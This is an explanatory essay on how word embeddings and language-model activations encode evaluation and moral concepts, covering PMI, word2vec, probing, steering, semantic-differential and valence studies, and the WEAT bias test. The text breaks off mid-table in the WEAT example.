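# What word embeddings and language model representations reveal about moral concepts in text

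## How words become vectors, and what is in dispute

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a program assigns to a word after processing a large body of text. The program uses the contexts in which each word occurs, without a dictionary. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors, so "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "mortgage". Embeddings came into wide use after 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a fast program for producing them. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, still begin by looking up a vector for each piece of text they process.

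Researchers soon noticed that the vectors for words people rate as good tend to lie towards one side of the space, and those for words people rate as bad towards the other. They have used similar methods to recover moral judgments, social prejudices and differences between cultures, although nobody wrote any of these into the program. Researchers disagree about what the findings mean. Text may encode evaluations, which a program picks up as it learns from the text. Or text may record only which words occur together, in which case the scale of good and bad comes from the researchers who looked for one. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what the numbers in the vectors represent, and the ideas behind them go back to two linguists of the 1950s.

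### The distributional hypothesis

The distributional hypothesis is the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. It is usually traced to the American linguist Zellig Harris. His *Distributional Structure* (1954) defined the distribution of an element of language (a sound, a part of a word, a word) as the sum of all its environments. An environment is the set of other elements that occur with it in an utterance, each in its own position. Harris wanted to describe a whole language this way, without appealing to history or meaning. He also argued that linguists could use distribution to estimate differences in meaning. If A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, he wrote, the distributions of A and B will often differ more too, because "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

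Harris compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". "Eye-doctor" could replace "oculist" in almost any sentence. The exceptions are mostly sentences that contain both words, such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor under a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares only some of these environments. For example, it would rarely appear in a sentence about having one's eyes examined by the same person for twenty years. Such a sentence might be true of somebody, but Harris added that its truth was irrelevant. The comparison depends on how often such environments occur with each word, or on whether a speaker would offer "lawyer" when a linguist asks for a word to fill the gap.

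Two of the limits Harris set on the idea matter for moral words. First, he denied that language and meaning match one to one. The structure of form resembles the structure of meaning in various respects but is not identical to it, and a person can have a feeling that the available language gives no ready way to express. Second, he distinguished whether a distributional structure exists in the language from whether it exists in the speakers. He held that it does exist in the language, in the sense in which any scientific structure holds of the data it describes. He called its existence in the speakers a question of fact, and for any particular habit of speech he wanted outside evidence, such as association tests or new expressions that speakers coin. The same distinction applies to a good-bad scale in word vectors, which could be a real regularity of the text without showing what its writers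 valued.

The field's slogan comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Few who quote it mention that he was discussing an insult. In *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, Firth (1957) gave the examples "You silly ass!" and "Don't be such an ass!", and said that one of the meanings of "ass" is its habitual occurrence with words like these. He called this collocation and warned readers not to confuse it with context, which for him included the people taking part, what they say and do, the objects around them and the effect of their words. He listed "praise and blame", along with blessing and cursing, among the kinds of speech that a linguist identifies when describing a situation. On his scheme, collocation supplies part of the meaning of "ass", but a linguist who wants to know whether a given "silly ass" was abuse or affection also has to look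 at who said it to whom.

After a close reading of both founders, Harris and Firth, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) concluded in *What company do words keep?* that the two held divergent theories of meaning. Harris treated language as a pattern that a linguist can detach from its surroundings, while Firth always began from the social setting. Computational researchers quote Firth but mostly follow Harris. Their work still has one close link to Firth, who described collocated words as standing in "an order of mutual expectancy". Brunila and LaViolette compare that phrase to pointwise mutual information, the statistic on which much of the later work rests. Sahlgren (2008) took a view far from Firth's, arguing that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning if one grants the assumptions of the distributional paradigm. Whether to grant them is a philosophical question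 that measurements on vectors cannot answer.

### From counts to vectors

To turn the hypothesis into numbers, a researcher chooses a window, say two words on either side, and runs it through the text. Every time a word w occurs with a context word c inside the window, the count for that pair goes up by one. The result is a table of co-occurrence, with a row for each word and a column for each context. Raw counts are a poor guide to meaning, because "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how common a context is near the word with how common it is overall:

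PMI(w,c) = log2[P(c|w)/P(c)]

Here P(c|w) is the share of w's contexts that are c, and P(c) is the share of all contexts in the text that are c. A PMI of 0 means c is as common near w as in the text overall. A PMI of 1 means it is twice as common, and −1 means it is half as common. A word's row of PMI values can serve as its vector.

An example with invented numbers shows the procedure. Suppose a text has only three contexts of interest, "condemned", "praised" and "reported", with overall shares of 0.225, 0.225 and 0.55. For "theft", the shares are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55. Its PMI is log2(0.40/0.225) = 0.83 with "condemned", log2(0.05/0.225) = −2.17 with "praised", and 0 with "reported", because "reported" occurs near "theft" at the average rate. For "charity", the shares are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55.

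| Word | Near "condemned" | Near "praised" | Near "reported" | PMI vector | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.55 | | |
| theft | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | (0.83, −2.17, 0) | −2.12 |
| charity | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | (−2.17, 0.83, 0) | +2.12 |
| bribery | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | (0.42, −1.17, 0.13) | −1.12 |

Researchers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the dot product of the vectors (the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The cosine is 0.99 for "theft" and "bribery" and −0.67 for "theft" and "charity".

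Cosine similarity measures overall closeness. To isolate one contrast, such as good against bad, researchers define a direction. Subtracting the vector for "theft" from the vector for "charity" gives (−3, 3, 0), and dividing by its length gives (−0.71, 0.71, 0), a direction of length 1. The words a researcher picks to define the direction, here "theft" and "charity", are called anchor words. The projection of any word is the dot product of its vector with this direction, and it measures how far the word lies along it. "Theft" projects to −2.12 and "charity" to +2.12. "Bribery", which is not an anchor word, projects to about −1.12, on the same side as "theft" and about half as far from zero. The cosine of 0.99 does not reflect that difference, because cosine ignores length.

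Many studies of moral language use this procedure on a larger scale. It placed a new word where most people would, without any moral rule or rating as input. But the score depends only on how often the word appears with "praised" relative to how often it appears with "condemned". Because "praised" and "condemned" are equally common overall, the projection of any word w here is log2[P(praised|w)/P(condemned|w)] divided by the square root of 2.

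The count behind the figure of 0.40 for "theft" rises by one with "The judge condemned the theft", but also with "Nobody condemned the theft" and "The poem mocks the bishops who condemned the theft of bread". A reader of the table cannot tell who condemned the theft, whether anybody did, or whether the writer agreed.

Topic causes a separate problem. Suppose that "detective" appears in the same crime reports as "bribery" and has the same shares, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. Its vector is then identical and also projects to −1.12, even if nobody in the text thinks badly of detectives. The projection also doesn't show how much people evaluate a thing at all. A word with shares of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, which writers almost always mention neutrally, still projects to −1.12 because the ratio of praise to condemnation is the same.

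A scale that matches people's ratings may still be matching ratings of pleasantness rather than morality. Psychologists call how pleasant or unpleasant people rate a word its valence. "Toothache" has low valence, although having one breaks no moral rule. A direction built from anchor words such as "charity" and "theft" could measure wrongness, unpleasantness or a mixture of the two, and the choice of anchors alone is not enough to determine which.

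### What word2vec adds to counting

Word2vec learns its vectors without building this table. Its best-known training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, starts with random vectors and adjusts them by trial and error. When it appeared, nobody had a good account of what the adjustments were converging on. Levy and Goldberg provided one in their 2014 paper, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*.

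Skip-gram gives every word a vector w and every context a second vector c. For each pair that occurs in the text, training pushes the dot product w·c up. For each such pair it also draws k random contexts, the "negative samples", and pushes their dot products with w down. Any particular pair therefore feels two pulls. The upward pull grows with #(w,c), the number of times the pair occurs. The downward pull grows with the number of times random drawing would produce it, which is k·#(w)·#(c)/|D|, where |D| is the number of pairs in the text. The pulls balance when e raised to the power w·c equals the first number divided by the second. Taking logarithms gives

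w·c = PMI(w,c) − log k

So the training method reproduces the PMI table, with one constant subtracted from every cell, as the product of two smaller tables, one holding the word vectors and the other the context vectors. Mathematicians call this factorising a matrix. Skip-gram does it implicitly, since the program never writes the PMI table down. (The logarithm here is the natural one, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

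If we subtract the vector for "theft" from the vector for "charity", the constant log k and the context's overall share cancel out of the equation. The dot product of this difference with the vector for "condemned" is then the logarithm of how often "condemned" occurs near "charity" relative to how often it occurs near "theft". In the ideal case, a good-bad direction in word2vec amounts to a list of such log ratios, one for every context in the vocabulary. This result gives considerable support to the view that embeddings merely summarise co-occurrence.

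The ideal case needs vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce every cell of the table independently, and real vectors have far fewer. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia, about 1.5 billion words with a vocabulary of 189,533, and used vectors of at most 1,000 dimensions. Skip-gram missed the best possible value of its objective by 6 to 7 per cent with 1,000 dimensions, and by 31 per cent with 100 dimensions and one negative sample. The errors are larger for rare pairs, because training penalises mistakes on frequent pairs more.

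Some of this inexactness is useful. Most word-context pairs never occur in a given text, and their PMI is the logarithm of zero, minus infinity. A common fix is to replace every negative value with 0. In the example above, this would shrink the projections to −0.59 for "theft", +0.59 for "charity" and −0.29 for "bribery", which keeps the order but loses the information that people rarely praise theft. Skip-gram has to compress the table into a few hundred dimensions, so it gives unseen pairs finite values that depend on the contexts of similar words. "Embezzlement" may never occur near "condemned" in some text and still get a vector close to that of "theft", because the two words share other contexts. An embedding can therefore extend a pattern of evaluation to words that nobody in the text evaluated. But the shared contexts may be about courts and police, in which case the similarity reflects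 a shared topic rather than a shared evaluation.

Levy and Goldberg found that the trained vectors and the PMI table performed about equally well on two standard tests that compare vector similarity with human judgments of word similarity. Methods that work directly on the table reached correlations of 0.69 and 0.74 with the human scores, and skip-gram reached 0.67 and 0.72. Skip-gram did clearly better on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", with 63 per cent correct against 47 per cent for the table methods. Training therefore helps with some tasks, although it uses only the same set of pairs as the table.

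The equation covers the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, whereas studies of values compare word vectors with each other. Although it is intuitive that skip-gram gives similar words a high dot product, Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof. The claim that a good-bad direction summarizes co-occurrence is therefore exact for products of word and context vectors, but a well-supported expectation for the comparisons between word vectors that researchers report.

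### From fixed vectors to activations

Word2vec assigns each word a single vector, whatever sentence it occurs in. "Execute" has the same vector in "execute a program" and "execute a prisoner", and that vector blends the two uses in proportion to how often each occurs. This is a serious defect for moral language, because so much depends on who does what to whom.

Language models removed this limit. They also begin with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, but then update every vector through a series of layers, using the vectors of other words in the same text. An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer while processing a particular text. The activation for "theft" in "Nobody condemned the theft" can differ from the one in "The judge condemned the theft", although both sentences add one to the count for "condemned" and "theft" in a co-occurrence table.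 Sentence encoders extend this idea by giving a whole sentence one vector, and are often trained on sentence pairs that people have labelled for similarity.

Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) trace large language models back to the co-occurrence models of the early 1990s, which recovered little more than the categories of words. The later models account for finer aspects of word meaning and related human behaviour, though they still miss some semantic phenomena. The biggest increase has been in the amount of context. A model that predicts the next word can draw on many pages of preceding text, where the count table used two words on each side, so it can in principle detect that a speaker is lying or that a narrator disapproves. Brunila and LaViolette object that a language model resembling the early model BERT, whatever its size, still has only text and leaves out Firth's context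 of situation. The objection applies most directly to models that learn from text alone. Many current systems also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers. Those ratings are themselves evaluations, so a good-bad direction in such a system may come partly from the raters as well as from the text.

Researchers who study activations often use two techniques, probing and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether some information can be read off them. A researcher might collect a thousand sentences that describe actions, have people label each action right or wrong, record the model's activation h for each sentence, and fit a rule of the form v·h + b, where a positive result counts as "right". The fitted weights v are a direction, so a probe closely resembles the projection in the theft example, except that labelled sentences determine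 the direction instead of a pair of anchor words. A successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information. To test that, the researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of v to the activations while it runs and checking whether the output changes, for example whether the model now calls a theft acceptable. Researchers can also steer word vectors by adding a direction to them and looking at which words lie nearby afterwards.

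### Moral Foundations Theory

Because a single scale from bad to good is a crude picture of morality, many studies of language models use Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt developed with several other psychologists. The theory holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns. Care covers suffering and cruelty, fairness covers cheating and unequal treatment, loyalty covers betrayal of one's group, authority covers disrespect for legitimate rank and tradition, and sanctity covers degradation and impurity. Some versions add liberty, the resentment of domination.

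Haidt and his colleagues call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individual people, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. The theory predicts that people who value care highly will tend to value fairness highly too, and that people who value loyalty will tend to value authority and sanctity. The psychologists have used this split to explain political disagreement, arguing that liberals rely mainly on the individualizing foundations while conservatives draw more evenly on all five.

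This prediction is useful for research on vectors because it could turn out to be false. A researcher can build one direction for each foundation, say from "compassion" against "cruelty" for care and "loyal" against "traitor" for loyalty, and compute the cosine between every pair of directions. If text carries the structure that the psychologists describe, the directions for care and fairness should be closer to each other than either is to those for loyalty, authority or sanctity. But the same split could also appear because loyalty, authority and sanctity are all common subjects in writing about armies, governments and churches, and words that share a subject lie close together whether or not writers group them morally.

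### Three claims

People often disagree about this research because they use the same words for different claims. "The model has learned morality" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the last.

The weakest claim, which we can call the readout claim, is that evaluative labels can be recovered from the vectors. It is true if a projection or a probe predicts people's ratings of words or sentences better than chance, on items that were not used to define the direction. The toy example passes this test with "bribery". The readout claim doesn't depend on why the labels can be recovered. It would still be true if the scores reflected only topic, with crime words scoring low because crime reports contain the word "condemned".

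The pattern claim is that the vectors carry a community's evaluative structure, meaning its ordering of things as better or worse, right or wrong, beyond topic and word frequency. To support it, a researcher has to hold topic fixed. The vectors for "detective" and "bribery" should differ in evaluation even if the words occur in the same reports, and so should those for "bribe" and "fine", which are both payments to officials. Comparing communities also helps. If two groups of writers discuss the same practice equally often but judge it differently, vectors from their texts should differ in the same direction as their judgments, and surveys or other outside evidence should confirm the difference. Harris asked for this kind of outside check before anyone attributed a distributional pattern to speakers.

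The stance claim is that the vectors carry evaluation itself, meaning a stance for or against something, and not just an accurate record of other people's stances. An anthropologist can chart in detail which foods a community finds disgusting without sharing the disgust, and the chart would fully satisfy the pattern claim. Supporters of the stance claim therefore need something more. For a text, they might argue that writers' approval and disapproval are part of what their words mean, so whatever captures the meaning also captures the approval. For a language model, they might cite evidence that a good-bad direction guides what the model does across many situations, roughly as a person's values guide conduct. Opponents reply that correlations among words cannot be for or against anything, however closely they match people's judgments.

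Better measurement can strengthen or weaken the readout and pattern claims. But two people could agree on every number in a study and still disagree about the stance claim, because they differ over what it takes to value something and how language relates to valuing.

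## The good-bad dimension in word vectors

Decades before word2vec, psychologists asked people to rate words and found a general scale from good to bad in the vocabulary. Their results became the benchmark for later attempts to recover that scale from text.

### Osgood's semantic differential

In the 1950s the American psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on many different seven-step scales between opposite adjectives, such as sweet and sour, rugged and delicate, or sacred and profane. They called the method the semantic differential and described it in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). Many of the questions had no literal answer, since an argument, for example, can't literally be sweet or sour, but people answered anyway. They tended to rate the same words as kind, beautiful and honest.

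Osgood's group analysed the ratings with factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few hidden numbers per word from which one can roughly rebuild the ratings on every scale. Three numbers accounted for most of the variation:

rating of word w on scale s ≈ a·E(w) + b·P(w) + c·A(w)

E, P and A are the word's evaluation, potency and activity, and the weights a, b and c differ from scale to scale. Evaluation was the main factor. Good-bad, beautiful-ugly, kind-cruel and honest-dishonest depend heavily on it. Strong-weak, large-small and heavy-light depend on potency, while active-passive, fast-slow and hot-cold depend on activity.

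Evaluation in this sense covers several kinds of goodness. Ratings for honesty, a moral quality, and beauty, an aesthetic one, are correlated closely enough that a single number can summarize both. A word's E therefore doesn't tell us whether people admire the thing, enjoy it or approve of it. The prominence of evaluation also depends partly on which scales researchers include, because factor analysis summarizes only those scales. If a questionnaire were full of near-synonyms for "good" and "bad", evaluation would account for a large share of the variation whatever people thought.

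### Scoring words by their neighbours

Turney and Littman (2003), in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, tried to compute a word's place on the evaluation factor from text. They chose seven positive anchor words (good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior) and seven negative ones (bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior). They then scored every other word by its pointwise mutual information with each set:

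SO(word) = Σ PMI(word, positive anchor) − Σ PMI(word, negative anchor)

SO stands for semantic orientation, their name for evaluation. With "praised" and "condemned" as the only anchors, the invented counts in the previous section would give −3 for "theft", +3 for "charity" and −1.58 for "bribery". A word's own frequency cancels out because the two sets of anchors are the same size.

They took their counts from AltaVista, a search engine of the time that indexed about 350 million English pages, or roughly a hundred billion words. It could report how many pages contained two words within ten words of each other. They tested the scores on 3,596 words labelled positive or negative in the General Inquirer, a dictionary built for social scientists. The sign of the score matched the label for 82.8 per cent of the words, compared with 55 per cent for answering "negative" every time. Accuracy was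 above 95 per cent on the half of the words with the strongest scores. With less text, accuracy on the full test set fell to 76 per cent for about two billion words and 61 per cent for ten million.

Accuracy dropped sharply when Turney and Littman replaced each of the fourteen anchors with a word that had the same dictionary label and almost the same frequency. The new negative set included "pick", "raise" and "capital", which count as negative because of phrases such as "pick on your brother" and "capital offense". A panel of 25 people rated the replacements as more dependent on context than the original anchors, and Turney and Littman thought this was probably why accuracy dropped.

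They also remarked that the anchors define semantic orientation rather than just training the method to detect it. Sceptics are therefore partly right that the scale comes from the researcher, who has to decide that "nice" and "nasty" mark the contrast of interest. But the labels for the other 3,596 words came from a separate dictionary, and no choice of anchors could have matched so many of them unless the text already contained the regularity.

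The method's word counts miss sarcasm, which reverses a sentence's evaluation without changing which words occur together. One reviewer recommended a bank only to people who enjoy a stranger's warm, sweaty hands in their pockets, and the method scored the sentence as praise, mainly because of the word "warm". Turney and Littman also point to "unpredictable", which is a criticism of a car's steering but can be a compliment to a film's plot. They argue that the word means the same thing in both phrases. If so, its evaluation depends on what people want from cars and films, and a single score can only average over such uses.

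### Evaluation in the vectors of language models

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) looks for Osgood's whole structure in large language models. It examines the fixed vectors that a model looks up before its layers process context, so the findings concern single words, not sentences.

The human ratings came from Boutyline and Ethan Johnston's survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the United States population. About 24 people rated each of 360 words on each of 40 scales. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 words that the models split into pieces, and 12 scales that duplicated others, gave unstable results or had too few antonyms to define a direction. That left 301 words and 28 scales.

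For each scale they collected ten pairs of antonyms, such as good-bad and great-awful, and averaged the differences between their vectors:

d = (1/10) Σ (positive − negative) / ‖positive − negative‖

The division gives each pair's difference a length of 1, so no pair dominates the average. A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its vector and d. Across the 28 scales, these scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7 in Gemma-3, a family of open models from Google, tested in three sizes. Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern somewhat more weakly. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in the ratings that the scores account for, from about a tenth on the worst scales to half on the best. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the survey.

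The scales also related to one another in the vectors much as they do for people. Kozlowski and colleagues computed the correlation between each pair of scales in the survey and in the vectors, then compared the two sets of correlations. They matched at 0.82 when the vector correlations used only the survey's words and at 0.73 when they used the model's entire vocabulary. Cosines between the scales' directions, which require no test words, matched the survey correlations at 0.76.

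To see how many dimensions are needed to describe this structure, they used principal components analysis, which finds the combination of scales that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first three components captured between 40 and 55 per cent of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with the roughly 11 per cent expected if the scales were unrelated.

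In the survey, evaluation captured the most variation, with "fraud" and "thief" at one end and "graceful" and "peace" at the other. Bad-good also contributed most to the leading component in all three Gemma models. The models' second component differed from Osgood's. Blank-colorful and bland-savory contributed most to it, and it ran from "plain" and "base" to "spicy" and "fiery", so Kozlowski and colleagues describe it as vibrancy rather than potency. The third, running roughly from "calm" to "rapid", resembled activity.

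Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the overlap between directions is accidental. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and many researchers treat the overlap as random interference. Whitening removes much of it by multiplying every vector by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The word vectors then have the same spread in every direction. If the overlap were only interference, removing it should have improved the match with human ratings or left it unchanged. Instead, the correlations fell by about 20 per cent on average, and Kozlowski and colleagues concluded that the overlap reflects real connections between the concepts. This is plausible, but whitening also magnifies directions in which the vectors hardly vary. Noise probably makes up more of the variation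 in those directions, which could explain some of the fall.

The steering experiment gives stronger evidence. It first measured the probabilities a model gave to "kind" and "cruel" when asked which it associates more with a word, such as "winter". The question was repeated with all ten antonym pairs and in both orders. The vector for "winter" was then moved along another direction, towards "beautiful" and away from "ugly", by 0.35 times its own length, and rescaled to its original length. When asked about kindness again, the model was more likely to call "winter" kind.

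Kozlowski and colleagues did this for all 28 directions and found that the side effect grew with the cosine between the direction they moved along and the one they asked about. This relationship was statistically significant in all three model sizes (p < 0.001). The side effect was largest in the smallest model, where it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

Part of this result follows from geometry. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word by 0.35 of its length along one shifts it by about 0.1 of its length along the other. The experiment also shows that the model's answers still follow this geometry after many more layers of processing. A direction that researchers built from antonyms therefore affects what the model does with a word, which the correlations with human ratings could not establish. However, the experiment measured only the associations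 the model reports, and calling winter kind is a figure of speech. The experiment did not test whether the same shift would change a judgment about how to treat somebody.

The Gemma models in the study had also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to answer requests, so their good-bad direction may not come only from text. Instruction tuning could not have affected Turney and Littman's result, which came from counts of web pages.

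### Why "good" lies close to "bad"

These methods all depend on telling opposites apart, which is hard to do with vectors learned from the contexts words appear in. "Happy" and "sad" can both describe a day, a feeling or a person, and "fast" and "slow" can both describe a car. Because antonyms share most of their contexts, their vectors tend to be similar. Taken literally, the distributional hypothesis would imply that they are near-synonyms.

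A word's vector can be more similar to that of its opposite than to that of a word with a related moral meaning, as an example with invented two-dimensional vectors shows. Suppose the first coordinate measures how often a word occurs in general descriptions and the second measures how much more often it occurs in praise than in criticism. Let "good" be (5, 1), "bad" (5, −1) and "virtuous" (2, 2). The cosine similarity is 0.92 between "good" and "bad" but only 0.83 between "good" and "virtuous". Subtracting "bad" from "good" gives (0, 2), which removes what the two words share and leaves only their contrast. Along this direction, "virtuous" scores +2, "good" +1 and "bad" −1.

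Subtracting one antonym's vector from the other's only partly isolates evaluation, because antonyms also differ in other ways. For instance, "good" occurs in greetings such as "good morning", and "bad" does not. Averaging over ten pairs weakens the effect of these other differences, since "great" and "awful" differ in other ways than "good" and "bad" do, but it can't remove a difference that most of the pairs share.

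The overlap between antonyms also makes it less likely that a good-bad direction merely separates topics, such as crime and weddings. If "kind" and "cruel" occur in writing about the same subjects, the difference between their vectors cannot consist mainly of subject matter. But other words that a researcher places on the direction may still score low because of their topic, as "detective" did in the earlier example.

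Writers' choice of conjunctions gives more direct evidence of evaluation. Turney and Littman describe an earlier program by Vasileios Hatzivassiloglou and Kathleen McKeown (1997) that used "and" and "but" to sort adjectives into positive and negative. A tax proposal can be "simple and well received" or "simplistic but well received", but "simplistic and well received" sounds wrong. Using conjunctions like these in 21 million words of text, the program was 78 to 92 per cent accurate, and it did best on adjectives that appeared in many conjunctions. "Simple" and "simplistic" hardly differ in topic, but a writer who chooses "but" marks a clash between two evaluations. A count of nearby words that ignores the conjunction loses that information.

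Later research showed that word vectors contain information about opposites that their cosines don't capture. Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, trained a classifier to tell synonyms from antonyms using four sets of ordinary word embeddings. It was right for 65 to 73 per cent of pairs. They then trained a small neural network to move the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. Accuracy rose to between 75 and 88 per cent on pairs whose words were not in the network's training data.

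A linear classifier may not be enough to tell antonyms from synonyms. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) compared antonym and synonym pairs in five sets of embeddings, from word2vec to two recent OpenAI models. When training and test pairs had no words in common, a linear classifier working directly on the vectors scored between 47 and 52 per cent, no better than guessing, while a small neural network reached 64 to 85 per cent. Luisto cites an explanation from earlier work that antonyms agree on most dimensions and differ on a few, which vary from pair to pair. For example, "hot" and "cold" differ in temperature, while "good" and "bad" differ in evaluation. A single direction for oppositeness also faces a mathematical obstacle, because swapping the two words reverses their difference vector but leaves them just as opposite. Neither problem applies to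 a good-bad direction, which represents one particular contrast and has a fixed positive end.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied activations instead of fixed vectors. They put pairs of words into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained a linear probe to classify each pair as synonyms, antonyms, a general term followed by a specific one, the reverse, or unrelated. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe identified antonyms with 91 per cent accuracy averaged over the layers and 98 per cent at the best layer. Antonymy was the easiest of the four relations to identify in all three models tested, and synonymy was the hardest. Cosine similarity barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms.

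Diera and Scherp also altered the few activation components that most influenced the probe. When they removed the components for antonymy from sentences about antonyms, the probe's answer changed from right to wrong in 62 per cent of cases in Llama. They measured the effect on the probe, not on the model's output, so they don't claim that the model uses this information when it writes. Their result also concerns opposition in general, and a model could represent "hot" and "cold", or "good" and "bad", as opposites without any information about which of the two is better.

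### Valence across languages and centuries

If evaluation in word vectors were an accident of one collection of English text, it should weaken or shift in other languages and periods. Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, tested this for valence, the pleasantness of words. ValNorm adapts a test that Caliskan and others had designed to measure prejudice against social groups. It starts with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant anchor words and gives each other word w the score

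[mean cos(w, pleasant) − mean cos(w, unpleasant)] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all 50 anchors

The numerator is equivalent to projecting the word's vector, scaled to length 1, onto the difference between the average pleasant vector and the average unpleasant one. ValNorm therefore uses the same kind of direction as Kozlowski and colleagues, but its 50 anchor words don't have to be pairs of opposites.

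The scores from seven sets of English embeddings correlated at 0.82 to 0.88 with students' pleasantness ratings of 399 words, which American psychologists published in 1986. These correlations are well above the 0.3 to 0.7 for Gemma-3, but the tasks differ. Kozlowski and colleagues tested 28 scales, many of which have little to do with pleasantness. Toney-Wails and Caliskan tested only pleasantness, and they suggest that the 1986 list gave the best results because it is short and designed to measure valence.

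For other languages they translated the anchors, had native speakers check them, and compared the scores with ratings by speakers of each language.

| Language | Words tested | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| English | 381 | 0.87 |
| Chinese | 269 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 381 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 381 | 0.83 |
| German | 370 | 0.80 |
| Polish | 375 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 379 | 0.73 |

The study also used embeddings of English text from each decade between 1800 and 1990. Because no ratings survive from most of that period, it compared every decade with the 1986 list of ratings. The correlations stayed between 0.75 and 0.82. Across the seven languages, associations between gender and science varied much more than associations of flowers and insects with pleasantness.

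The stability is real, but the choice of anchor words and rating lists made it easier to find. Psychologists had picked the anchor words because people rate them consistently, and most of the rating lists outside English are translations or adaptations of one English list. Human ratings correlate at 0.83 to 0.96 between languages, so vectors that match the ratings in one language will tend to match them in another. Many individual words could also have changed since 1800 despite the correlation of 0.75 with ratings from 1986. Among the 143 words that all seven languages shared, "execution" and "party" had the least consistent ratings, although the overall variation was small.

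*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) supports the main finding. It compared directions for valence, arousal and dominance in English, Polish and French, and found weaker differences for valence than for the other two. The remaining differences between English and Polish were slight, with words about talent, esteem and education towards the Polish side and words about accusation and suspicion towards the English side. The comparisons with French produced so many plant names, technical terms and proper names that they support little beyond the broad agreement. Researchers have also extended the method to activations, starting with Wolfe and Caliskan's *VAST* (2022), a valence test for models whose vectors change with context.

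### Pleasant and right

Fairly simple arithmetic can thus recover valence from text, and the readout claim holds for it. However, the vectors match people's ratings of pleasantness, and several of the rating lists use a scale from unhappy to happy. "Malaria" and "vomit" score low on such a scale, but like "toothache" they involve no wrongdoing. The General Inquirer's labels are even broader. Its positive words include "absorbent", presumably because absorbency is useful in products such as towels.

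Survey respondents also blur the distinction between pleasant and right. In the survey that Kozlowski and colleagues used, the evaluation component was most closely related to two scales, bad-good and sick-healthy. In ordinary vocabulary, pleasantness and rightness mostly go together. Kindness, for example, is both pleasant and right, and cruelty is neither. A direction that measured only pleasantness would therefore agree with many moral ratings. Whether the moral directions in later studies measure anything more is a separate question. The most useful words for answering it describe things that can be pleasant but wrong, such as revenge, or miserable but right, such as testifying against a friend.

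## Word association tests for social bias

Low scores on the pleasantness scale have more serious consequences for words about people than for words like "vomit". If first names common among Black Americans score low, the vectors may reflect the prejudices of the people who wrote the training text. The best-known test for this kind of bias is modeled on a psychological experiment that measures reaction times.

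### The Implicit Association Test

In 1998 the psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Participants use two keys to sort words that appear one at a time on a screen. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share the left key, while insects and unpleasant words share the right. In another round, insects share a key with pleasant words instead. Most people sort faster in the first round, and researchers use the difference in speed to measure how strongly they associate flowers with pleasantness. Other versions replace flowers and insects with names or faces of Black and white people, or with words for men and women.

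The psychologists wanted to measure attitudes that people would not report or might not know they had. Researchers still disagree about what the test measures. Participants can predict their own scores quite accurately, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test reveals attitudes hidden from them. Some psychologists also attribute part of the delay to the effort of switching between sorting rules.

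### From reaction times to cosines

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines in place of reaction times. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan described it in a 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, and *Science* published the final version in 2017. ValNorm, the pleasantness measure, is a later adaptation of WEAT.

The test needs four lists of words. X and Y contain the target words, such as flowers and insects. A and B contain the attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, which play the part of anchor words. Each target word w gets the score

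s(w,A,B) = mean cos(w, words in A) − mean cos(w, words in B)

and the effect size compares the two target lists:

effect size = [mean s over X − mean s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

Here is an example with invented cosines, using two flowers, two insects, two pleasant words and two unpleasant ones.

| Word | "joy" | "gift" | "pain" | "rot" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
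| rose | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| tulip | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
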